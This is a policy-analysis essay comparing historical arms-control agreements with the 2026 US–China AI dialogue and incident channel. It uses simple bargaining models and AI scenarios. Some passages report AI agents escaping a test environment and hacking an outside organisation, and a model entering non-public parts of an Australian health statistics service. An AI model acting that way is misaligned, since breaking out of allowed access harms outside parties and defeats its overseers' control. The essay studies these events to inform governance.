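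In return for Japan's acceptance of the lower ratio, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including Hong Kong, Guam and the Philippines. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes accepted this because he believed Congress would refuse to pay for major bases there in peacetime. Japan thus became the strongest naval power in its own region, while the Americans gave up little that they were likely to have built.

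### What the treaty left uncapped, and why it ended

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Negotiators could not agree on them, largely because France, which could not afford a battleship fleet as large as Japan's, wanted to be free to build smaller ships. The final treaty caps the total tonnage of only capital ships and aircraft carriers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). A country could build as many other warships as it liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. Several navies soon built large cruisers. A conference in 1927 failed to limit them, and the United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on limits until 1930, in London.

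The wish to save money also helped to create a new kind of fleet. The treaty let each country convert two ships it would otherwise have scrapped into large aircraft carriers, "in order to effect economy". Japan turned two unfinished capital ships into the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

The treaty saved Japan a substantial amount of money. By 1924–25 the navy took about 15% of Japanese state spending, according to Hansard (1925), compared with about a third before the conference, although the 15% figure leaves out a special war fund. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who became prime minister the day after the conference opened, told parliament that the country could now have "a little surplus for the future".

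The battleship limits held for almost 15 years. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Many Japanese naval officers had never accepted them. On the day Japan agreed to 60% of the American tonnage, a witness saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that war with America "starts now". A year later, Japan's armed forces adopted a defence policy that named the United States as their main potential enemy.

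Cost also became a weaker restraint. Takahashi was again finance minister after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. He took the country off the gold standard and had the central bank buy government bonds, which made weapons much easier to pay for. He later tried to hold military spending down, and rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936. Hamaguchi, who had complained about the budget in 1921, overruled the naval staff as prime minister to accept the limits of 1930. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died of his wounds the next year.

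### Russia's appeal to save money in 1899

An earlier appeal to end an arms race because of its cost had failed. In 1898 Russia's war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, expected Austria-Hungary to buy quick-firing field guns. Russia was still paying for new rifles, so he suggested that the two countries agree to do without the guns. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, objected that such an offer would advertise Russia's poverty. The government appealed to all the powers instead. Hughes quoted this appeal at length in 1921, including the Tsar's complaint that the latest weapons were "destined to-morrow to lose all value" when someone invented better ones.

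At the conference in The Hague the following year, Russia proposed that governments freeze the size and budgets of their armies for five years. The German military delegate answered that the German people were not collapsing under their taxes and were growing richer. The delegates founded a court of arbitration and banned a few weapons, such as expanding bullets, but they declared only that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable". Another conference in 1907 passed a similar resolution. Germany had declared beforehand that it was absolutely opposed to discussing disarmament, and Russia had by then adopted its own quick-firing gun.

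In 1899 the complaint about cost came mainly from Russia, which was struggling to keep up, while in 1921 the leading power also wanted to spend less. In the bargaining model, if racing becomes more costly only for the weaker side, that side will accept worse terms, but the leader has no reason to ask for less. For example, raising the rival's cost from 0.05 to 0.15 reduces the smallest share it will accept from 0.15 to 0.05 and leaves the leader's at 0.75. Russia was asking for an equal freeze, and Germany gained nothing by granting one.

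### The Soviet Union's military burden

The late Soviet Union carried a much heavier burden, though nobody knew exactly how heavy. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%, mainly because it had underestimated how much Soviet weapons cost to make. For the mid-1980s it estimated around 15–17%, compared with about 6% in the United States. Official Soviet budgets hid most of the spending even from senior politicians. Gorbachev recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov refused his request to see the budget in the early 1980s. Gorbachev later put the true burden at 20% of output and 40% of the state budget.

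In 1986 the price of oil, the Soviet Union's main export, fell by about half. That October, according to his aide Anatoly Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev told colleagues preparing for the Reykjavik summit that if they made no compromises, they would be drawn into "an arms race beyond our power" and lose it. These notes are stronger evidence than the memoirs because he was speaking in private, before the concessions of 1987.

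The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made the best-known case for the economic explanation in a 2000–01 article in *International Security*. They argue that Soviet growth had lagged for years, and that the rivalry cut Soviet industry off from the international production networks that were making Western companies more inventive. They see retreat as the most likely response for almost any Soviet leadership, and point out that even conservative officers and officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas admitted that the country could not keep up.

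The historian Robert English replied in the same journal that these conservatives wanted a different remedy, with more discipline at home and smaller concessions abroad, and that the country could probably have got by for years. Many of Gorbachev's advisers had wanted to join the Western world since the 1950s and 1960s, long before the economy was in serious trouble. English does not deny that decline helped them, but he thinks it led to disarmament only because of these particular people.

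The timing supports English's account of the missile treaty. By the CIA's estimates, Soviet military spending was still rising in 1987, and medium-range missiles were only a small part of it. The large cuts came after December 1988, when Gorbachev announced that he would reduce the armed forces by 500,000 men. Brooks and Wohlforth better explain why so few people in the leadership tried to stop him. North Korea has carried a comparable burden for decades and kept building missiles, so poverty alone does not make a government disarm.

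The burden was also much heavier on the Soviet Union, which may help to explain the unequal terms. The Soviets destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the 1987 treaty, and Reagan kept his missile defence programme.

### Why scenario writers leave cost out

A battleship earns no money for the government that buys it, but in AI 2027 and most similar scenarios, a company can sell the AI systems it builds, spend the revenue on more computing power and use its AIs to develop better ones. These scenarios therefore tend to treat the race as an investment that makes the racers richer.

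If they are right, cost works against a deal. Suppose that racing earns each side 0.05 of the prize's value instead of costing it that much. With p = 0.8 and no risk of ruin, the leader now demands at least 0.85 and the rival at least 0.25. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no agreement is possible. A deal becomes possible only if both sides put the risk of ruin at 10% or more.

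### Does AI pay for itself in 2026?

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect roughly $500 billion of combined capital spending that year, much of it on AI. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion, more than the $139.5 billion in cash its operations brought in during 2025. Companies have increasingly borrowed to cover such gaps. By Bank of America's count, five large American cloud companies sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, more than four times their average for the previous five years.

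Revenue is smaller but growing very fast. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, and the company had committed to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing power over eight years. Anthropic's annual rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. This growth makes the scenarios' assumption plausible, but early in 2026 it was still a forecast, and investors and lenders were covering the gap between revenue and spending.

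Chinese companies spend much less, partly because American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Alibaba promised in 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and ByteDance reportedly planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. China's specialised AI developers earn little so far. Zhipu, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million. But state banks and investment funds could cover losses of this size for a long time.

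Neither country is under nearly as much economic strain as the countries in the earlier cases. The $500 billion is about 1.6% of American economic output, roughly a tenth of the share that the CIA estimated the Soviet Union spent on its military. Private companies pay most of it, so no finance minister has to find the money or get a legislature to approve it each year.

### What would make cost matter

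Cost could bring the two governments to negotiate only if the race came to cost much more than it earned. That could happen if each new generation of models cost several times as much as the last while customers went on paying about the same. Companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, whereas a battleship could serve for 20, so they would soon have to decide again whether to buy replacements. In AI 2040, the datacentres under construction by 2028 cost twice the US military budget, and spending on that scale might strain even a rich country.

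High costs alone would probably lead companies to cut back without a treaty, much as investment stalls in the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario. Cost can produce an arms agreement only if AI earns less than it costs but still looks powerful enough that neither government dares to stop alone.

The cost would also have to fall on the two governments. The US government might rescue an AI company that could not repay its debts, on the grounds that China would otherwise win, or pay directly for datacentres that private lenders would no longer finance. Congress would then vote on the cost of the race every year, as it did during the naval race in 1921, and some of its members would represent voters who already resent datacentres for raising their electricity bills. China's finance ministry would have to weigh spending on chips and power stations against pensions and local government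 debt.

Both governments would need to feel this pressure at about the same time. If only American investors lost confidence, China could reasonably wait for the United States to slow down on its own. If only China ran short of money, it would be asking a richer rival for an equal freeze, as Russia did in 1899.

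## What brought the United States and China to AI talks in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China discussed AI at a round of trade talks, then agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In November, according to the US treasury secretary, their presidents agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. When the talks began, both governments had enough money for AI and still wanted to win the race, and the US president had just called fears of AI a "hoax". The talks began three years before the deal in AI 2040, which the two governments reach in 2029 after two years of shocks and an election about AI.

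The two governments have not yet released the minutes or cables that might explain why they held talks, so the best evidence is the order of events and the contents of the agreements.

### What was already under way

The two countries had talked about AI before. Officials from the Biden administration met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the meeting at a summit. No second round followed. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

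Most of the major diplomatic meetings of 2026 were also planned before the year's AI shocks. In November 2025 Donald Trump accepted an invitation to visit Beijing in April 2026 and invited Xi to Washington later that year. China was due to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the United States was due to host the G20 summit in Miami in December.

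In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in its ability to hack, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. For a government, such a model is both a danger and a weapon, because criminals could use it against banks and an intelligence service could use it against a rival's ministries. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

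Trump's visit to Beijing was delayed until May, so it took place after the Mythos announcement. Later events suggest that the summit produced at most a decision to talk, although some accounts credit it with an AI protocol. China's commerce ministry described a session in September as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations. Both governments then announced that they were establishing a dialogue and a channel, which they probably wouldn't have needed to do if they had settled a protocol in May.

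In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked another organisation. METR published its report on the incident about three weeks before the September talks.

### One week in September

On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and mentions the AI talks in its last sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's fuller list for the same round, including tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

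The incident channel seems to have been an American proposal. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating it during that weekend's meetings. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

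Xi arrived in Washington on Wednesday for a three-day state visit. By China's account, he told Trump that the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summed up the meeting as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

On Friday, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the channel. China announced the same two measures on Saturday 26 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the "next round" of the dialogue would be in November, which implies that the New York session counted as the first.

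The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Here it means AI in general, not the superintelligence that scenario writers describe. China's announcement calls the technology "artificial intelligence".

Washington quickly set limits on where the talks could lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

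### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the third Trump–Xi meeting of the year to "advance" the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He said the governments had agreed to establish the incident channel, but did not say that it was working.

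Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he adds that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese magazine Caixin used a broader headline for its report on the meeting, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. The headline did not mention the military.

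There is little sign that the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate session. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had announced no date for it apart from the summit. Bessent's account of the trip in AsiaOne covers the leaders' agreement on military decisions but doesn't mention a meeting of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or rules for the channel. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough. Either way, they had published no results from the detailed work they postponed in September.

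### Trump's changing position

Trump's public statements on AI risk changed several times during the autumn. The Associated Press reported the "hoax" remark, the Washington Examiner reported the task force, Reuters reported the remark about guardrails, and Bloomberg reported the speech in Shenzhen.

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said or did | What the two governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Six days from their first AI session |
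| 24 September | Was reluctant to add guardrails, to preserve the American lead | Holding the Washington summit |
| 4 October | Announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton | Leaving details for November |
| Early November | Said "I don't mind guardrails" if they did not leave the US far behind China | Preparing for Shenzhen |
| 19 November | Said AI's "bad elements" need careful management but opposed "any form of robust regulation" | Agreeing on human control of military decisions |

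The softer remarks came after the September agreement, so they cannot explain it. They may partly be a response to the midterm elections of 3 November, which went badly for Trump.

The "hoax" remark is harder to reconcile with the idea that fear of catastrophe led Washington to negotiate. But a president can dismiss the risk of human extinction and still worry about a cyberattack on a power grid, and the American proposal covered threats to national security. The United States also gives up none of its lead in AI by agreeing to a warning channel, which may be why Trump could accept one within two weeks of calling the larger danger a hoax.

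### The hacking model and the escaped agents

The timing fits the idea that Mythos could have helped bring about the talks, since it appeared about a month before the Beijing summit and five months before the New York session. Bessent's wish to compare ways of testing models before release fits too, because an American company had held back a model that year because it was dangerous.

But the same ability gave Washington a reason to race. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. In the bargaining model, a powerful hacking system can raise both the risk of ruin and the leader's chance of winning. The first makes the leader more willing to settle, and the second makes it less willing.

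The July incident fits the agreement better. It came two months before the talks and showed that an AI could break into an outsider's computers without anyone deciding to attack them. If an American model did this to a Chinese hospital or bank, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche likewise warns that without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

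Chinese commentary makes the connection more directly. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that both countries need to know at once when a model goes out of control or escapes, and calls the incident channel a first step towards meeting that need. But the post was written after the agreement, and neither China's announcement nor the reported part of Bessent's November speech mentions the OpenAI incident. The match in content makes it likely that the incident influenced the channel, but does not prove it.

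EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The case shows how much the United States and China still have to define about when one must warn the other. The system belonged to Australia's government rather than China's, and the intrusion apparently did little harm. Washington might not have had to report it under a narrow rule about threats to national security, but would have had to under a rule that covered every escape.

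### Pressure from voters and companies

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too fast, but neither Bessent nor Chinese officials were reported to have cited public opinion as a reason for the talks. The autumn's protests and the dismissals and warnings of AI company insiders came after the September agreement. Public worry may have made the talks safer for Trump to hold, but it is less likely to have triggered them, because his administration was still opposing regulation at home and abroad while it negotiated.

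Industry influenced events mainly through what it built. By restricting Mythos, Anthropic signaled to governments that it thought its own product was dangerous, and the incident involved OpenAI's agents. At the summits, industry had other interests. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was present in both Beijing and Washington, and his company stood to gain more from permission to sell chips to China than from a warning channel.

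### Negotiating from a lead

Bessent treats the American lead as something to protect during the talks. He told CNBC that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, and that the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy was the second-tier H200, under licence. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas datacentres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

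The American lead in AI does not explain why the talks happened in 2026, because the United States was also ahead in 2024 and 2025. The lead does help explain why Washington is unlikely to discuss a cap on AI development.

A warning channel avoids this problem because the two sides do not have to agree on what the lead is worth. In the bargaining model with its usual numbers (p = 0.8, c = 0.05), imagine a 2% chance that someone mistakes an AI accident for an attack and the result ruins both countries. If a channel halves that chance, the value of the race rises from 0.734 to 0.742 for the leader and from 0.146 to 0.148 for the rival. Both gain slightly without giving up any of their chance of winning. The numbers are invented, but they show why rivals can agree on such a measure when one is well ahead.

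### What the summit calendar explains

The trade talks and the state visit explain the date of the agreement better than any AI event does. The teams that met in New York were economic negotiators, and they held the AI session during the eighth round of trade talks. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November. Officials may have agreed to create a channel and left its rules for later because they needed something for their leaders to announce on Friday.

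The AI measures were also a small part of a large package. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists a two-month extension of the trade truce, lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal, and export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The report says the summit produced "no major breakthroughs". It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries last longer.

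But there were summits in earlier years too. The one in November 2023 led to the Geneva meeting on AI, which produced neither an incident channel nor a second session. The comparison is imperfect because relations were different then and the United States had a different president. It still suggests that summits are enough to produce talks about AI, but that an incident channel needed something more. The obvious new factors in 2026 are a model with alarming hacking abilities and an AI that broke out of its test environment.

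### The reasons Beijing gives

China officially explains the AI talks mostly in terms of its relationship with the United States. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue integral to "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the general formula Beijing has adopted for relations with Washington. The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for putting the formula into practice, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If Beijing values the formula for its own sake, AI is a useful subject to include, because talks about it treat China as one of two powers responsible for the technology.

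Guo also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Yuyuan Tantian called for China to participate fully in discussions about AI and for more countries to have a voice. Kratsios had just rejected anything resembling global control of AI, so the two governments agree on talking but not on what the talks should eventually lead to.

The Chinese reasons for talks also include the dangers of AI. Xi spoke in general terms of preventing its misuse and abuse and keeping it under human control. Yuyuan Tantian more specifically calls for the two countries to decide together what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report. It argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, and that building this record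 requires reports.

In a Caixin article, Abiri calls the channel a good first step but argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because notification helps only after something has gone wrong. Caixin says such articles do not represent its own position, and this one is not evidence of what Chinese officials would accept.

Chinese officials did not say they wanted talks because China was losing the race, but they would have been unlikely to admit it. Their proposals are consistent with that motive, since rules about misuse and human control would bind both countries without freezing China's smaller stock of computing power.

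### How deep the agreements go

| Result | What the governments announced | What they left open | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Exchanges on risks and benefits | Agenda, and a separate date for the November session | Talks |
| Incident channel, September | A direct way to warn of serious AI incidents | What to report, who staffs it, and what happens after a warning | Confidence measure, agreed in principle |
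| Military crisis communications, September | A plan to sign a memorandum | Most of the details | Confidence measure, not specific to AI |
| Human control, November | Human involvement in major military actions, by Bessent's account | What "major" and "involved" mean, and how to check | Political statement |

The incident channel most resembles the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl, but it is much less complete, and AI officials have no shared definitions to start from. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust might hinder even that.

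The statement on human control is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it may not require either country to change anything. A Pentagon directive from 2012 already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who approves an AI's list of targets in a few seconds could arguably count as human control, and a satellite cannot show whether a person approved a strike. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the statement would work.

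### Shared danger, wider diplomacy or a gesture

If the talks were a response to shared danger, the 2026 shocks had roughly the effect that scenario writers expect from warning shots. The strongest evidence for this reading is the incident channel, which addresses a problem that had just become real. But shared danger does not explain why the governments handled that problem through trade officials, in the week of a state visit, and then had published no rules by the end of November.

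Those facts make more sense if the AI talks were a by-product of wider diplomacy. The two leaders planned to meet four times in a year and needed subjects they could agree on, and AI safety was easier to agree on than Taiwan or chips. If so, the dialogue depends on the wider relationship and might stop if the trade truce collapsed, whatever happened in AI. The weakness of this account is that it doesn't explain why Bessent spent his time on AI when diplomats had many other harmless subjects to choose from.

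The most sceptical reading is that both governments wanted to look responsible while they raced. Trump's rejection of "robust regulation" on the day he and Xi reportedly agreed on human control supports this reading, as do the chip restrictions announced that week. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the leaders' approaches in Shenzhen as contrasting. But a measure that limits no weapons can still be more than a gesture, as the 1963 hotline was.

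The most plausible account combines all three explanations. The diplomatic calendar determined when the talks took place, the year's incidents probably supplied the subject, and Washington's confidence in its lead limited how much the two sides agreed. The AI channel's slow start does not yet show that Trump and Xi were insincere. The hotline took almost five months to go from agreement in principle to a working line, and less than three months will have passed since they agreed on the AI channel when they meet again, as planned, in Miami in mid-December. Both countries could define a reportable incident and name the officials who would answer a warning without losing any ground in the race. If they still have not done so by next spring, the sceptics will have the better case.

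## What the cases share and what statistical studies add

The United States and China announced their AI dialogue and warning channel about two months after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Of the historical cases, only the 1981 missile talks followed their likely trigger as quickly. The table counts months from the event that best explains each negotiation.

| Trigger | Months to first result | Deepest result | How long it lasted | Comparable event that led nowhere |
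|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak: Pasechnik's defection, 1989 | 7 (talks) | Confidence measure, after 35 | Under 4 years | Gouzenko's defection, 1945 |
| Demonstrated danger: ozone hole, 1985 | 28 (Montreal Protocol) | Limit | Still in force | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Demonstrated danger: Chernobyl, 1986 | 5 (accident treaties) | Confidence measure | Still in force | Sverdlovsk, 1979 |
| Protest: fallout from Castle Bravo, 1954 | 56 (test moratorium) | Voluntary pause | Almost 3 years | Nuclear freeze campaign, 1982–83 |
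| Protest: marches against missiles, 1981 | 2 (talks) | Limit, after 74 | 31 years | Marches of October 1983 |
| Fear of losing: rival build-ups and a tied Senate vote, 1969 | 8 (agreement in principle) | Limit, after 34 | 30 years for missile defence, 5 for launchers | Baruch Plan, 1946 |
| Near-war crisis: Cuba, 1962 | 8 (hotline) | Limit, after 10 | Still in force | Kargil, 1999 |
| Cost: Congress turns against the naval race, 1921 | 5 (conference) | Limit, after 8 | Almost 15 years | Hague conference, 1899 |
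| Demonstrated danger, probably: escaped AI agents, 2026 | 2 (talks) | Confidence measure, agreed in principle | Too early to tell | Biden–Xi summit, 2023, and a single AI meeting |

In AI 2027, nine months pass between the whistleblower's leak and the treaty. The five historical limits took 8, 10, 28, 34 and 74 months, so nine is possible but fast. None of the five followed a leak. These lags depend on where the count starts. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban crisis, but almost five years after test-ban talks opened in 1958.

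The two limits negotiated fastest covered battleships and atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could monitor without sending inspectors. The 1987 missile treaty, which required inspectors, took the longest to negotiate.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

A well-known theory of arms control is based on this difference. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if both built fewer weapons, yet they rarely agree to. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that governments refuse because inspectors who can catch cheating also learn other things, such as where the country is weak and what to bomb.

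In one model, a state can arm in secret while its rival watches. If the rival expects arming, it can go to war or build weapons of its own. Under a deal, the rival rewards the state for holding back and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deal saves the two sides 10 in all and the watcher offers the whole saving as the reward. Cheating costs 1 and has a 20% chance of producing the weapon before the next check. If the weapon gains the cheat 30, cheating is worth 5 on average (20% of 30, less 1) before counting the lost reward. The cheat loses the reward if the weapon succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if the watcher detects the attempt first. The expected loss reaches 5 when the watcher has a 37.5% chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If the weapon gained the cheat 50, the watcher would need an 87.5%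 chance for the expected loss to match the value of cheating.

Spies and satellites might provide the first figure, but the second probably requires inspectors. Suppose that any inspection good enough to catch more than 60% of attempts would also reveal enough about the country's defences to make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and there is no deal. In the model, if inspectors learned only whether the country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

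The trade-off is worse for things that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and for sites that hold other secrets. Cheating on a limit on superintelligence would bring a very large gain, and software is easy to hide, so the limit would need unusually good detection.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory with case studies rather than a regression. They chose Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but it does not measure how often the trade-off decided the outcome.

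In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also organised his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors had to examine both. But the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials worried that inspections would endanger the regime. The US government mostly took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he had weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

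Between the wars, governments could limit battleships because spies and newspapers would notice anyone building one. Limits on armies and aircraft needed inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that its stocks of some war materials had fallen "to a dangerously low level". If France had found out, it would have had less reason to trust Britain's promise to defend it.

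A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, and a similar one succeeded in 1972 once satellites could count silos. The 1987 treaty covered mobile missiles, which satellites could miss. American negotiators wanted inspections at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled for access to one missile factory and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar device, which distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical by the neutrons their warheads gave off. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

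The theory is better at explaining which limits are possible than why governments seek one in a particular year. Weisiger (2024) makes the related complaint in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that participants in the wider debate turn to enforcement before asking why adversaries negotiate at all. Governments can also use inspection as an excuse for not agreeing to a limit, as the United States apparently did over missiles with multiple warheads.

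AI datacentres are harder to monitor than battleships but easier than germ laboratories. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a large training cluster is an industrial installation whose power use, cooling and dependence on a concentrated chip industry help outsiders to monitor it. But finding a datacentre is much easier than learning what its chips are computing, and an inspector who could learn that might also see trade secrets or military work. In AI 2040's Plan C, the talks fail because the United States will not admit Chinese inspectors, as the theory would predict.

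### Leadership change and unrest

Statistical studies offer more evidence on timing. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2014), a doctoral dissertation, used data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other causes, it found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely.

The proposed reason is uncertainty rather than trust. Suppose a government gains 10 if both sides keep a deal and loses 10 if its rival cheats. Inspections reduce that loss to 4 but subtract 1 from the government's payoff in either case. If the government puts the chance of cheating at 90%, a deal is worth −3.6 even with inspections. Then a new leader takes over in the rival state, and the estimate falls to 60%. The government still thinks cheating is more likely than not, but a deal is now worth 0.6 with inspections, compared with −2 without them. Between states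 on better terms, political upheaval instead creates doubts that lead them to write down an informal understanding and add some light reporting.

In a 2026 book with the same title, Vaynman applies this to the 1987 missile treaty. Three months before the signing, Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel, where they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had written in late 1986 that Reagan was in trouble at home after the Iran–Contra scandal and a lost midterm election. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped make the treaty possible.

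Trump's poor midterm results might have had a similar effect in Beijing, but the leaders had already agreed on the AI channel. The next scheduled change of American president is in January 2029, the same year as the deal in AI 2040.

Even if upheaval makes agreement more likely, the chance in any one year is small. Vaynman's book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year worldwide.

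*Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, a 2018 study, finds that when the groups that keep a leader in power change, the probability that a rivalry ends "rises dramatically". But rivals can sign arms agreements without ending their rivalry, as Washington and Moscow did several times. Large shocks such as world wars and civil wars also tend to come before the end of long rivalries, as well as before the start of new ones. These shocks are all far larger than a leaked memo or a hospital accident.

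### Why hawks find treaties easier to ratify

A president who wants a treaty usually knows more about the rival than most senators do. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that this puts dovish presidents at a disadvantage. A dove might want to cut weapons even if the rival was going to cheat, so the proposal alone does not reassure a doubtful senator. A hawk's proposal is more reassuring because a hawk would propose cuts only if they looked safe.

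A dovish president can get around this by winning over a senator who is both hawkish and well informed. The concession required, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium, is usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is credible even if everyone knows what the president conceded to get it, because the senator would have demanded much more to support a dangerous treaty.

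Their list of major US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties since 1945 contains 15. Congress eventually approved all nine signed by Republican presidents, but only four of the six signed by Democrats. This difference could easily be chance, since two failures distributed at random would both be Democratic treaties about one time in seven. The bargaining behind the votes is better evidence of a real difference. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed the Senate without opposition. In 2010 Barack Obama had to promise a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to win approval for his, and only 32% of the Republicans who voted supported it.

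The president in AI 2040 takes office promising to end the race, so sceptical senators would have reason to demand large concessions in return for their support. They might ask for more military AI or new datacentres outside the agreement, which could undo part of what the deal was meant to achieve.

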